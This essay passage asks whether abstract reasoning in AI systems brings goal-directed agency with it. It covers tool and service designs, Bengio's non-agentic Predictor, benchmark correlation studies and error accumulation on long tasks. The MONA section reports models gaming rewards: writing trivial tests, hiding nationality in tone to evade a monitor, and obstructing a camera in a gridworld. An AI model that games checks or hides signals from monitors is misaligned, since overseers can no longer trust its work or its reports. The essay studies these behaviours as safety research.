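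Another problem is that the best plan may require the AI to act. *Tools want to become agents* points out that a plan has to use its owner's resources well, and the AI is one of those resources. If the administrator asks for the cheapest way to keep the site running all year, the correct answer may be to give the AI a login and let it manage the server. The tool can recommend this without any desire for power. The administrator can refuse, but then has to accept a worse plan.

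### Bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questioned whether advanced AI has to resemble a single mind and proposed thinking of it as a large collection of services. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. To fix a server, for example, one service might read the logs, another propose a repair, and a third test the repair on a copy, each stopping when its part is done.

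Drexler attributes general intelligence to the whole collection of services, including those that develop new services. He accepts that the collection can supply agents, but denies that they are "a natural or necessary engine of progress" (quoted on the EA Forum). He therefore rejects the idea that progress in reasoning depends on building agents.

A chain of bounded services still needs a coordinator to decide which service to call next. A coordinator told to repair one fault can stop when the repair passes its test, but one told to keep the shop selling has no natural stopping point, so the chain becomes an open-ended agent. Since 2019 developers have also moved towards single large models that handle many kinds of task, whereas many readers of the report had pictured a separate model for each. People can still give a general model a small job with a deadline, but that limit is set by the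 software around the model, and the same model can later run an open-ended project.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, wants to train AI systems to reason without pursuing goals. The "Scientist AI" that he and his colleagues proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* combines a world model, which produces theories to explain data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. The system returns probabilities and takes no actions. The administrator could ask how likely the site is to take payments if she restores Tuesday's backup. Scientists could use it to choose between experiments, and developers could use it to check each of an agent's proposed actions. It could also describe how a deceptive agent would behave without being deceptive itself.

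*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes the plan more precise. The input is a fixed collection of statements, each labelled as an observation or as somebody's claim. If an engineer wrote that the database was healthy, the collection records that the engineer wrote it, and the network, called the Predictor, has to estimate separately whether it was. Bengio and colleagues hope the Predictor will learn to explain what people write instead of imitating it, and so won't pick up the writers' motives. Its output is a probability for a statement in a given context. For harder questions, a second component proposes intermediate statements, like the steps of a proof sketch, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is to be true.

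The central rule is that, in training, the developers may never favour one version of the Predictor over another because of the effects its answers would have on the world. They can still train it to predict consequences, and if they later observe what happened after an answer, they can add the observation to the data for a future training run.

Accuracy alone would not keep a system from pursuing goals, as an example from Bengio and colleagues shows. A number moves one step right or left at each turn, and the published forecast influences which way it goes. Publishing any probability from 1/4 to 3/4 for a step right makes that the true probability. A forecaster that wants the number near 5 can keep it there by announcing 3/4 whenever it is below 5 and 1/4 whenever it is above, and every forecast will still be correct.

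Their rule has a formal version, *consequence-invariance*, that excludes this policy. Right and left are interchangeable in the example, so an invariant forecaster has to treat them as mirror images. If b(z) is the amount by which the forecast chance of a step right exceeds 1/2 when the number is at z, then

b(−z) = −b(z).

Someone steering towards 5 pushes right at both 3 and −3, which breaks the rule that mirrored positions get opposite pushes. Steering towards 0 follows the rule, because 0 is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the world has, which the paper does not analyse.

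The main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the odds of some specified harm beyond a set limit even with a safety filter in place:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of untrained Predictors that are dangerous at any given level of training error. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. With made-up numbers, if R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

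The argument depends on whether both factors, R and C, are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a serious harm would take many wrong answers that fit together, and that C is modest because nothing in the training rewards such a pattern. They admit that training might favour dangerous Predictors by accident, and that the argument for a small R weakens if the dangerous patterns barely affect the training error. Soares would presumably say that a network good enough at prediction contains a planner, and that planners are not rare among good networks. The theorem doesn't refute him, because it assumes that they are rare.

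One objection is that a competitive system has to run searches and experiments. Bengio and colleagues answer that ordinary code around the Predictor can take these actions. People can read and audit this code, which also contains the safety filter. The filter withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of harm too much. Because the filter chooses outputs by their consequences, the whole system does pursue a goal, but people assign that goal and can inspect it. Goals that are harder to inspect could still arise if developers trained the Predictor on feedback from its own actions, or if an optimizer formed inside the network and its reasoning did not appear in the written explanations. The paper does not cover the safety of full agents built on top of the Predictor.

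So far this work consists of mathematics and a list of requirements. The paper specifies what the labelling of statements must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. Bengio still told Fortune that he was now very convinced that people can build AI systems without hidden goals, according to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026).

### Rewarding each step by a forecast

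A model can also act over many steps while somebody else supplies the foresight. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested one such training method, *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"). It resembles the hourly reviewer that Greenblatt described, but comes with experiments.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action that maximizes the present reward plus the expected later ones:

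r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA drops every later reward and adds one term:

r₁ + A₁,

where A₁ is an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The state of the task goes in and an action comes out, as with any agent. But the training gives the model no reason to prepare a trick at turn 3 that pays off at turn 40. A model that earned its reward for a green status page might learn to weaken the monitoring script early in the repair. Under MONA, weakening the script earns credit only if the overseer thinks it a good idea at the time.

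In the first of three experiments, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The team rewarded the tests for being correct, but not for covering the problem well, and rewarded the program for passing them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, then programs that passed them without solving the problem. It earned high reward but scored low on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA model earned less reward but wrote better programs. Both methods rewarded each step by exactly the same rules, and the result held over ten training runs of each. The team had to prompt the model to act as a bad programmer at the start because it was already too good at such problems to improve much.

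In the second experiment, the model rewrote invented loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one from the rewritten text alone. The model could do better by cheating, because nationality always indicated the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A second copy of the model penalized any mention of nationality.

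The ordinarily trained model soon stopped triggering penalties but still scored higher than is possible without knowing nationality. It had learned to hide the applicant's nationality in its tone. One applicant was a Welsh teacher whose application was marked for acceptance in the data, and the model described her finances favourably. When the researchers changed only her nationality to English, it wrote that the same income left "very little disposable income". Changing the nationality labels across the data sharply reduced this model's score, which showed that its decisions depended on them. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without nationality, and the same change did not affect its score.

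The third experiment used a simple grid world and no language model. An agent earned a point for each of two blocks it pushed into a hole, but a camera ended the game when it detected a block going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead obstructed the camera and pushed in both blocks. The MONA agent pushed in one, as intended. When the researchers made the overseer's forecasts less accurate, the MONA agent had to plan further ahead to do well. Even with very noisy forecasts, some planning horizon let it do well without cheating.

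Another loan experiment shows how easily the benefit disappears. It replaced the overseer's opinion with an apparently better measure: a frozen copy of the model finished the task, and the result served as the approval. The hidden signals came back because the model learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the frozen copy. The overseer's forecast has to rest on whether a step looks sensible, without using what happened afterwards. This is an odd requirement for developers, who usually regard real results as the best feedback they can get.

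Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The method can't prevent cheating within one step, such as a program that stores the expected answers. It also leaves the model with a reason to impress the overseer and doesn't stop it from pursuing schemes it picked up elsewhere in training. It may also reduce performance. AlphaGo's Move 37 against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to experts, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. The team doesn't recommend MONA for current systems because the risks from those systems are still limited.

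The language-model tasks had only two steps each, so they are weak evidence about a repair that takes hundreds of steps. They show that developers can change how far ahead training teaches a model to scheme without changing the model or the step-by-step rewards. The MONA model is still an agent, but training teaches it to plan ahead only as far as the overseer can follow.

### Would an agent reason better?

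Gwern's essay is the strongest case against all such designs, and it makes two independent claims. The technical one is that systems able to choose their own actions will be better at inference itself. These actions include deciding which parts of an input to concentrate on, deciding how long to keep computing, picking examples to learn from, and designing experiments.

Choosing which examples to learn from can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose we want to find the traffic level at which a server crashes, to within a thousandth of the possible range. Testing random levels would take about a thousand trials, but testing the midpoint of the remaining range each time takes only ten. Gwern cites the general result for simple problems of this kind, which is that choosing the examples reduces the number needed for an error of ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

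In other cases a passive learner hardly learns at all. A robot arm moving at random almost never grips an object, so a recording of its movements contains almost no successes to learn from. An arm that can try things gets a little closer to gripping the object and builds on that progress. AlphaGo reached a professional level by learning to predict human moves, but became superhuman only by playing against itself.

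Gwern also gives what the essay calls a trivial proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose only to answer. Gwern notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof also compares the best possible systems, not the ones a laboratory can afford to build. Gwern concedes that agents are harder to build, can need much more computing power to train and may use data less efficiently in some cases.

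I think the examples show less than the title suggests. The program that keeps testing the midpoint chooses all its experiments, but it isn't trying to make the server crash or stay up. A network that gives some words more weight than others controls only its own calculation. AlphaGo's self-play took place entirely on a simulated board. These examples show that reasoning improves when a system can choose what to look at and compute next. Choosing actions for their effects on the outside world is a further step, and Gwern's argument requires it only when the knowledge has to come from that world, as with the robot arm.

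Bengio and colleagues exploit this gap. They allow a component that learns which tools to call, provided that it counts a call as a success when the predictions improve. But they forbid training the Predictor through live trial and error, so it couldn't learn to grip a cup as the robot arm does. Somebody would have to record the attempts and retrain it on them. This would be a serious handicap for work that depends on fast experiments, though nobody has measured how serious.

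Language models have since provided evidence for both sides. They gained much of their ability by predicting a fixed body of text, the kind of passive learning Gwern ranks lowest. But people wrote that text while pursuing goals, and Gwern regards learning to imitate them as a form of reinforcement learning.

### Why buyers prefer agents

The economic case for systems that act would hold even if a system that only reasons were equally intelligent. Gwern writes that people want to be at their destination, rather than get good advice about the route. Requiring a person to approve each step also slows everything down. If human approval takes up half the time of each decision at a trading firm, making the algorithm ten times faster makes the firm only 1.8 times faster, and no improvement to the algorithm can more than double the firm's speed. Human judgment may also not be worth the delay. In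 chess tournaments that paired people with programs, the humans at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

This argument is strongest against Karnofsky's tool, where a person carries out every action. It is weaker against MONA, which needs the overseer's forecasts only during training, and against the Scientist AI, whose surrounding code can run without waiting for a person. Those designs have to compete on quality instead, and a company that gives up moves like AlphaGo's Move 37 for safety may lose to one that doesn't.

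TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* reported in 2025 that companies such as OpenAI and Google were investing heavily in agents, aiming to create virtual employees that could do almost any job. Bengio called the choice between agents and the benefits of AI a false one. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, say that laboratories make AIs agentic because it makes business sense. They also claim that training AIs to be effective tends to make them more driven, whatever the developers want. If only the business claim is true, a law or a change in demand could stop companies from turning reasoning systems into agents. If the claim about training is also true, a company that wanted to build only a tool might fail to do so.

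At the scale of today's largest models, the closest thing to a test is the ordinary chatbot, which answers questions. It is an imperfect example because developers train chatbots with rewards, and The Argument's reviewer notes that even a question typed into a browser can lead the AI to plan research, carry it out and work around errors. Nobody has trained a Scientist AI at that scale. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* put the initial funding of LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to develop it, at $30 million, in an industry worth roughly $1 trillion. Bengio said he planned to demonstrate the method first and then persuade donors, governments or laboratories to pay for a full-sized version. Hardly anyone has spent the money to try building a powerful reasoner without goals, so the lack of one is weak evidence that it can't exist.

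## Do reasoning scores and agent scores rise together across models?

Nobody has built a powerful reasoner without goals, so we have to look at models trained for many purposes at once. Developers and outside testers publish many test scores for these models, and we can use them to check whether the models that prove more theorems also do better at agent tasks such as restoring servers.

The scores come from *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking them. GPQA Diamond and AIME test reasoning. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students. SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench and τ-Bench test acting. In SWE-bench Verified, a model in a harness tries to fix a real bug in a public software project. In Terminal-Bench it does jobs from a command line, and in τ-Bench it serves simulated customers.

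### From a table of scores to one factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed a single "general intelligence", or *g*, to explain this. Researchers now apply his method to AI, with models in place of people.

Researchers start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Because the benchmarks use different scales, they subtract each column's average and divide by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. Each entry then shows a model's position relative to the others. Next they calculate the correlation between every pair of columns, which runs from −1 to 1. Finally, they find the *first principal component*, the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differ most. If all its weights are positive, it works as an overall score.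 The second component is the weighted sum that captures as much of the remaining difference as possible while being uncorrelated with the first.

In the simplest case, all K benchmarks correlate with one another at the same value r, and the first component's share of the total variance is

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K.

The first principal component explains 10% of the variance in scores if ten benchmarks are unrelated, and about 75% if every pair correlates at 0.72. To decide how many components to keep, researchers run the same analysis on a same-sized table of random numbers and keep only the components that are larger than the random ones.

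*Factor analysis*, a closely related method, is designed to separate what the benchmarks share from what is specific to each. It gives each benchmark a *loading*. If there is only one shared factor, the loading is the benchmark's correlation with that factor.

A large factor doesn't have to correspond to any single ability. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes the statistical pattern from the claim that one capacity causes it. Godfrey Thomson proposed an old alternative to Spearman's view, in which each test draws on a sample of many small abilities. Tests correlate because their samples overlap, which produces a general factor even without a general ability.

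### One large factor and a faint second one

The largest of the studies that include agent tests is *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026). It analysed the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variance. In humans, psychologists usually attribute 40% to 60% to *g*. GPQA Diamond had the highest loading on the factor, at 0.943. The two agent tests also had high loadings, 0.834 for Terminal-Bench and 0.818 for τ-Bench.

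If one factor is enough to explain the scores, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings. That product is 0.943 × 0.834, or about 0.79, for the science questions and the command-line jobs, and 0.68 for the two agent tests. Under this model, science scores therefore predict command-line scores better than scores on the other agent test do. We would expect the opposite if acting were a separate skill.

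The result depends on which reasoning tests are included, however. Haznitrama and colleagues also gave ten models Raven's matrices, the pattern puzzles that psychologists use to measure abstract reasoning in people. Scores on the picture version had almost no correlation (0.09) with the models' average on standard benchmarks. They correlated strongly (0.87) with scores on ARC-AGI-2, another set of visual puzzles, though only six models had taken both tests. Difficulty processing images may explain much of this, since the models generally did worse on images than on text. But the puzzles test abstract reasoning more purely than a chemistry exam does, and the general factor seems weakest on them.

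Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, calculated rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks, which measure how closely two benchmarks agree on the order of the models. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. (Epoch AI gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one place and 15 in another.) According to Epoch AI, models that are good at mathematics tend to be good at coding and reasoning too.

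That is a small drop, but the categories were mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other". None was for agent tasks, so the 0.68 doesn't measure how reasoning correlates with goal pursuit. Some pairs of benchmarks also had as few as five models in common.

A second analysis, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, bears more directly on agents. Its first principal component captured about half the variance, with positive weights on everything from GPQA Diamond (0.30) to SWE-bench Verified (0.23). The second component was only borderline significant against random data, but its largest weights form a pattern:

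| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Weight on the second component |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office tasks in a simulated software firm | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operate a desktop computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operate a desktop computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Build factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | −0.26 |
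| VPCT | Predict simple physics from a picture | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Answer questions about videos | −0.35 |

All the positive weights belong to agentic tests, and all the negative ones to mathematics or vision tests. The analyst first read the component as "good at agentic tasks, but bad at vision", and perhaps at mathematics. A colleague said it was Claude, Anthropic's model family. The five models at the agentic end were all Claude models, and the five at the other end were all from OpenAI, including both the small, cheap GPT-4o-mini and the much stronger GPT-5.

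So there may be a second component that separates acting from mathematics, and it seems to depend on who built the model, but the evidence is thin. Many cells of the table were empty, and Epoch filled them with estimates from the five most similar models. These estimates probably exaggerate how strongly the columns correlate, which would make the second component look smaller than it is.

### What the calendar does to a correlation

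Newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, so scores on almost any two tests will correlate strongly across several years of models, even if the tests measure unrelated abilities.

Suppose a model's theorem score is T + U and its repair score is T + V. T depends only on the release date and has a variance of 16 across the table. U and V are the model's individual strengths at theorems and repairs, each with a variance of 4, and they are independent of each other and of the date. The scores have only T in common, so their covariance is 16. Each has a variance of 16 + 4 = 20. The correlation is

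r = 16 / √(20 × 20) = 16 / 20 = 0.8.

Models released on the same day have the same T and differ only in U and V, so the correlation among them is zero. A customer choosing between two new models could not use how well they prove theorems to predict which one is better at repairs.

With ten such tests, the earlier formula gives the first component (1 + 9 × 0.8) / 10, or 82% of the variance. That is more than the 75% that Haznitrama and colleagues found, and here release date alone produces it. They report no correction for release date, and Epoch AI reports none in its two analyses, though it does warn about the problem. Epoch AI's scores for METR's time horizon run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two in the same order.

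Newer models also tend to score higher on agent tests. *SkillForgeBench* (2026), which checks whether agents respect constraints on their results and on how they work, found correlations above 0.68 between release date and each of three scores. In its fitted trends, the scores rise by 1.1 to 2.2 percentage points a month.

Two studies removed the trend over time. Krakauer took 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks, fitted a straight line of score against date for each benchmark, and analysed how far each model fell above or below the line. Date explained 47% of the variance in scores on school arithmetic problems and 72% on GPQA Diamond. After the trend was removed, scores on different benchmarks still had an average correlation of 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell only from 90% to 77%. So a model that scores well for its age on one of these tests tends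 to score well for its age on the others. But all five tests (general knowledge, two kinds of mathematics, short programs and science) require only written answers, and in none does a model have to act on anything and respond to the result. The study therefore supports a general factor in answering questions, but doesn't show whether that factor extends to agent tasks such as repairs.

The straight line may also not remove all of the trend, because scores tend to rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again near 100%. Models from the same period will then score above or below the line together on several tests, which looks like a shared ability.

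The other study, *One Capability or Many?* (2026), included benchmarks of economic performance, which are probably closer to practical work than a science exam is. Release date accounted for about half the variation in models' scores on the study's first factor. When the study adjusted every benchmark for date, this factor's share of the variance that the benchmarks had in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The drop grew to 24.1 points when the study counted each base model once instead of treating its different settings as separate entries. The economic benchmarks still belonged mainly to the first factor after the adjustment. This is the best sign so far that release date alone doesn't explain the link between reasoning and useful work, though economic value is different from pursuing a goal over many steps.

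Epoch's first component should capture most of the improvement that models share over time. The second component is uncorrelated with the first by construction, and it can't simply reflect release date, because Claude models from June 2024 sit at the same end of it as Claude models from a year later. With much of the shared trend removed, the second component separates agentic tasks from mathematics.

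### Size, and the risk of correcting too much

Network size, like release date, can create a general factor. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, fitted several statistical models to results from a public leaderboard and found that the dominant factor was largely a proxy for network size. A statistical model that treated size as a separate influence on abilities fitted the data better and better predicted results on benchmarks that weren't used to fit it.

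It isn't obvious that we should subtract the effect of size, though. If enlarging a network improves both its theorems and its repairs, a laboratory that does so to get better theorems will also get better repairs, even if it doesn't want them. That is a kind of coupling, and it may be the kind that matters to someone worried about risk. A developer can avoid it only if there is another way to improve the theorems that doesn't also improve the repairs.

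Correcting for release date raises a similar difficulty, because date stands in for more computing power, better data and new training methods. If each year's improvement in reasoning directly caused that year's improvement in repairs, both would rise over time, and removing the trend would remove the effect we are looking for. A correlation that survives the correction is good evidence of a link among models of the same age, but there could still be a link if the correlation disappears.

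### When the models are too much alike

The best-known evidence against a correlation comes from *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025). *APTBench* compares the scores of *base models* on tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding with their finished versions' scores on agent tests. Base models have completed pretraining but not the later stages of training. Six models with nearly equal scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (between 86 and 88), differed by 30 points on SWE-bench Verified. GLM-4.5 scored below 80 on grade-school mathematics, where DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi-K2 scored above 92, yet it repaired software about as well as they did. Across the 12 models compared, most of the correlations between general tests and agent tests were negative.

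Part of this comes from the choice of models. Most of them scored between 80 and 90 on MMLU and on the mathematics test, while their scores on SWE-bench Verified ran from about 20 to over 60. When a group differs very little on one measure, that measure can't predict much. If the correlation is r in a varied group and we pick a group whose spread on the first test is only u times as large, the expected correlation becomes

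r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²),

assuming a straight-line relation with even scatter. A correlation of 0.8 falls to 0.32 when the spread shrinks to a quarter. And with 12 models, two unrelated tests will show a correlation of up to 0.58 in either direction 19 times out of 20, so a true value of 0.32 could easily come out near zero. (Some scores were missing, so several comparisons used fewer than 12.) A whole set of negative values is harder to put down to the narrow range, but the comparisons reuse the same few models, and one unusual model can pull many of them down together.

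The later stages of training are another possible cause. Two base models may be equally knowledgeable, but only one developer may then train its model on thousands of practice software repairs. The 30-point gap may mostly reflect that decision. It would still be evidence against the strongest form of coupling, since a model can evidently have knowledge and simple mathematical ability without being good at software repair. It is much weaker evidence about hard reasoning, because MMLU mainly tests what a model knows and grade-school arithmetic no longer separates good models from very good ones.

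*AgentVQA* (2026) tests newer models' visual understanding in situations that agents face. Its ranking of them has a correlation of 0.59 with their ranking on GPQA Diamond, a harder reasoning test made up of science questions. That correlation is clearly positive but leaves a lot of room for exceptions, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came second on *AgentVQA* but fifth on GPQA Diamond. Across 12 models, the correlation between *AgentVQA*'s spatial planning questions and a matching interactive test was much higher, at 0.895.

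A test seems able to predict how well a model will act without requiring it to act, provided the questions cover the right things. Qin and colleagues turned records of successful agent runs into multiple-choice and completion questions. A base model might read the first several steps of a software repair and have to choose the next one. In the example of the failed web server, it would read the log up to the expired password, then choose between looking for the new password, rebooting the machine and declaring the job done. Scores on these questions correlated strongly with the finished models' results on SWE-bench Verified, which the general tests had failed to predict. Some of the questions came from the same family of software faults as SWE-bench, which must have strengthened the correlation.

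*PACE* (2026) extends the idea to ordinary reasoning tests. It argues that repairing software requires planning, writing code and checking the result, and that cheaper tests involving no action also measure these skills. On this argument, carefully selected questions from those tests could stand in for an expensive agent test. If this works, the general benchmarks must already contain the useful questions, mixed with many that have little to do with acting. A weak correlation between whole benchmarks could then hide a strong one between parts of them. Such a result would also fit Thomson's account of small, overlapping abilities at least as well as Spearman's account of one large ability.

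### Has the general factor already weakened?

Krakauer claims that the general factor rose and then fell. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven models from the following months, and 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to release models trained to reason at length before answering. If correct, this would suggest that specialized training in reasoning is weakening the correlation between abilities.

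Krakauer concedes that four models are far too few to establish it. The fall could also come from the tests, because as the best models approach full marks on an older benchmark, the remaining differences between their scores are mostly luck, which doesn't correlate across tests. When Krakauer added models to the table one at a time instead of splitting them by period, the first component stayed above 90%.

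Krakauer also removed the general factor. Seven of the ten remaining correlations among five benchmarks were negative, and they averaged −0.24. Competition mathematics grouped with science questions, and school arithmetic grouped with writing short programs. Krakauer calls these groups "reasoning" and "execution", but "execution" here means working through a calculation or producing code on request, so the split is not between reasoning and acting.

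The negative values are also less striking than they look. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights in the general factor, so removing it is close to subtracting each model's own average. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to roughly zero, so a high score on one test requires low scores on others. If the remaining scores varied equally on all five tests, their average correlation would be about −1/(5 − 1) = −0.25, whatever abilities the models had. The overall negative sign is therefore not evidence about those abilities, though the particular pairs of tests that still rose together may be.

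### Two worlds with the same table

Even if a large study of models from a single month found that good theorem-provers were also good at repairs, we wouldn't know why. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, so all a developer can do is raise that ability, which improves everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities that each take their own work, and developers do all of that work because customers want all the abilities. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

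If abstract reasoning and real-world goal pursuit are deeply linked, a model trained only to prove theorems will also be able to restore servers. If the link is contingent, it won't be able to, and the strong correlations in today's tables reflect what companies choose to pay for.

In the analysis, the Claude component is a small piece of evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on agents that write software and made no similar effort in mathematics, and its models of that period were not exceptional at mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on specialized practice environments for particular industries, which suggests that practice in one area doesn't improve everything, though specialized practice could be the quickest way to improve a product even if skills transferred well. The truth could easily lie between the two worlds, with some transfer and some separate effort.

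One proposed way to tell them apart is to test models on something unusual that no developer has prepared for. In the deep world, models with high general scores should still do well. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they don't know what counts as unusual. Researchers can get around this by training copies of one model on different tasks, because they then control the practice each copy gets.

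### Similar growth from different levels

Correlations also don't measure how good the models are in absolute terms. Calculating one involves subtracting each column's average and dividing by its spread, so the result reflects only how the models compare with each other at repairs, even if none of them can finish one. METR's time horizons do measure absolute ability, in human working time.

METR's original measurements covered software and research tasks that take people between one second and 16 hours. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reported that time horizons on those tasks had doubled every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. It found similar exponential growth in other domains, but different horizons. These results date from July 2025, and horizons have lengthened since then.

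The similar growth adds only a little evidence that the two abilities are coupled, because abilities that improve in the same years, at companies that invest in all of them, can grow at similar rates without helping one another.

The difference in levels is more informative. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its screen than for mathematics. If that gap were the same for every model, the two kinds of horizon would correlate perfectly, and an administrator could use mathematics scores to rank models for work on screen, even though every model's horizon for that work would be far shorter. At one doubling every seven months, closing a 40-fold gap takes about three years and closing a 100-fold gap takes almost four.

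## Why do strong reasoners sometimes fail at long tasks?

A model can do well at mathematics and still have a short time horizon for practical work. Poor perception explains part of the gap METR found. A more general cause, separate from perception and goals, is that a long task gives a model more chances to make a mistake, and one mistake is often enough to ruin the result.

### Small errors, many steps

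Suppose restoring the web server takes t steps and the model gets each step right with probability p. If errors are independent of one another and any error is fatal, the chance of finishing is p^t. To find the length H at which the model succeeds with probability s, we set p^H = s and take logarithms:

H = ln s / ln p.

| Chance of getting a step right | Length finished half the time | Length finished 80% of the time |
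|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | 2 steps |
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps |

A model that is right 99% of the time would come near the top of almost any exam, but it would fail more than half of all 70-step repairs in which every step has to be right. So a strong reasoner can fail at long tasks even if it isn't missing a separate ability to act.

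*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that short-question tests make progress look slower than it is. A model that improves from 99% to 99.9% accuracy gains less than one point on such a test, but its horizon grows tenfold. When p is close to 1, halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon. Horizons can therefore keep growing exponentially, as those measured by METR have, while single-step accuracy improves by less and less.

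Neither assumption holds in real tasks. Many errors aren't fatal, because a failed command prints a message and the model can try something else. If a model gets 99% of steps right and corrects nine in ten of its errors before they do any damage, only 0.1% of its steps cause lasting harm. Its horizon rises from 69 steps to 693, ignoring the time the corrections take. Learning to correct mistakes can therefore extend the horizon as much as learning to make a tenth as many. This fits METR's view that horizons have grown partly because models recover better from mistakes.

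Errors also aren't independent, and here the formula can be too optimistic.

### Following a plan that somebody else wrote

Sinha and colleagues tested whether models can carry out a long task when they don't have to plan it. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned whole numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. Each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The words were the plan and the dictionary contained all the knowledge needed, so the model only had to carry out the steps.

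Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But even for the best of the first group, Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model answering without a chain of thought, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. The models became less accurate as they went on, even when each turn was judged only on whether it added the right number to the previous total, correct or not.

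Either the growing length of the conversation or the model's own earlier mistakes in it could have lowered accuracy. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, small models still did worse than at the start, but models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. As the share of errors rose, all of these models made more mistakes, and larger size did not reduce this effect. A model trained to predict how a text continues may follow a run of wrong answers with another.

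Letting the models think before answering removed this effect. Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to write a chain of thought were as accurate at turn 100 when the history contained only wrong answers as when it was correct. The training may have taught them to aim for the right answer instead of a likely continuation of the text. Or they may have benefited from starting afresh, since the setup removed their earlier chains of thought and they didn't refer back to their old answers. Deleting the earlier history also helped the models that didn't think.

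Thinking also helped when a model had to carry out many steps within one turn. Without a chain of thought, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably add more than six numbers. With one, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, while Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Sinha and colleagues attribute failures on long tasks to execution rather than reasoning. Yet in their own experiment, models could execute more steps because of thinking, which developers had trained for mathematics and code. This is modest evidence that abstract reasoning and goal pursuit develop together, though the task is far simpler than a server repair. Nothing unexpected happens in it, and the model could use a calculator.

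*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025), a small study, suggests that feedback alone doesn't keep models from failing at long tasks. It tested two 2025 models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so eight disks take at least 255. The models could either write out the whole solution at once or make one move at a time, with software tracking the disks, blocking illegal moves and showing the new position.

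When the models played the Tower of Hanoi move by move, they failed on smaller stacks than when they wrote out the whole solution at once. They went round in loops, returning to earlier positions and often repeating moves that hadn't helped, although they could see their whole history. The puzzle is famous, so a model writing out the whole solution may partly be reciting it, which is harder to do one move at a time. The study covered one puzzle with a single run in each condition, so it doesn't show how common such loops are.

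### The step that looks best now

A model can also carry out every step correctly and still fail because it made a bad choice near the start. On the server, rebooting often looks like the most sensible next step. But if the only record of the fault is in temporary memory, rebooting erases it, and even careful work afterward has to proceed without that record.

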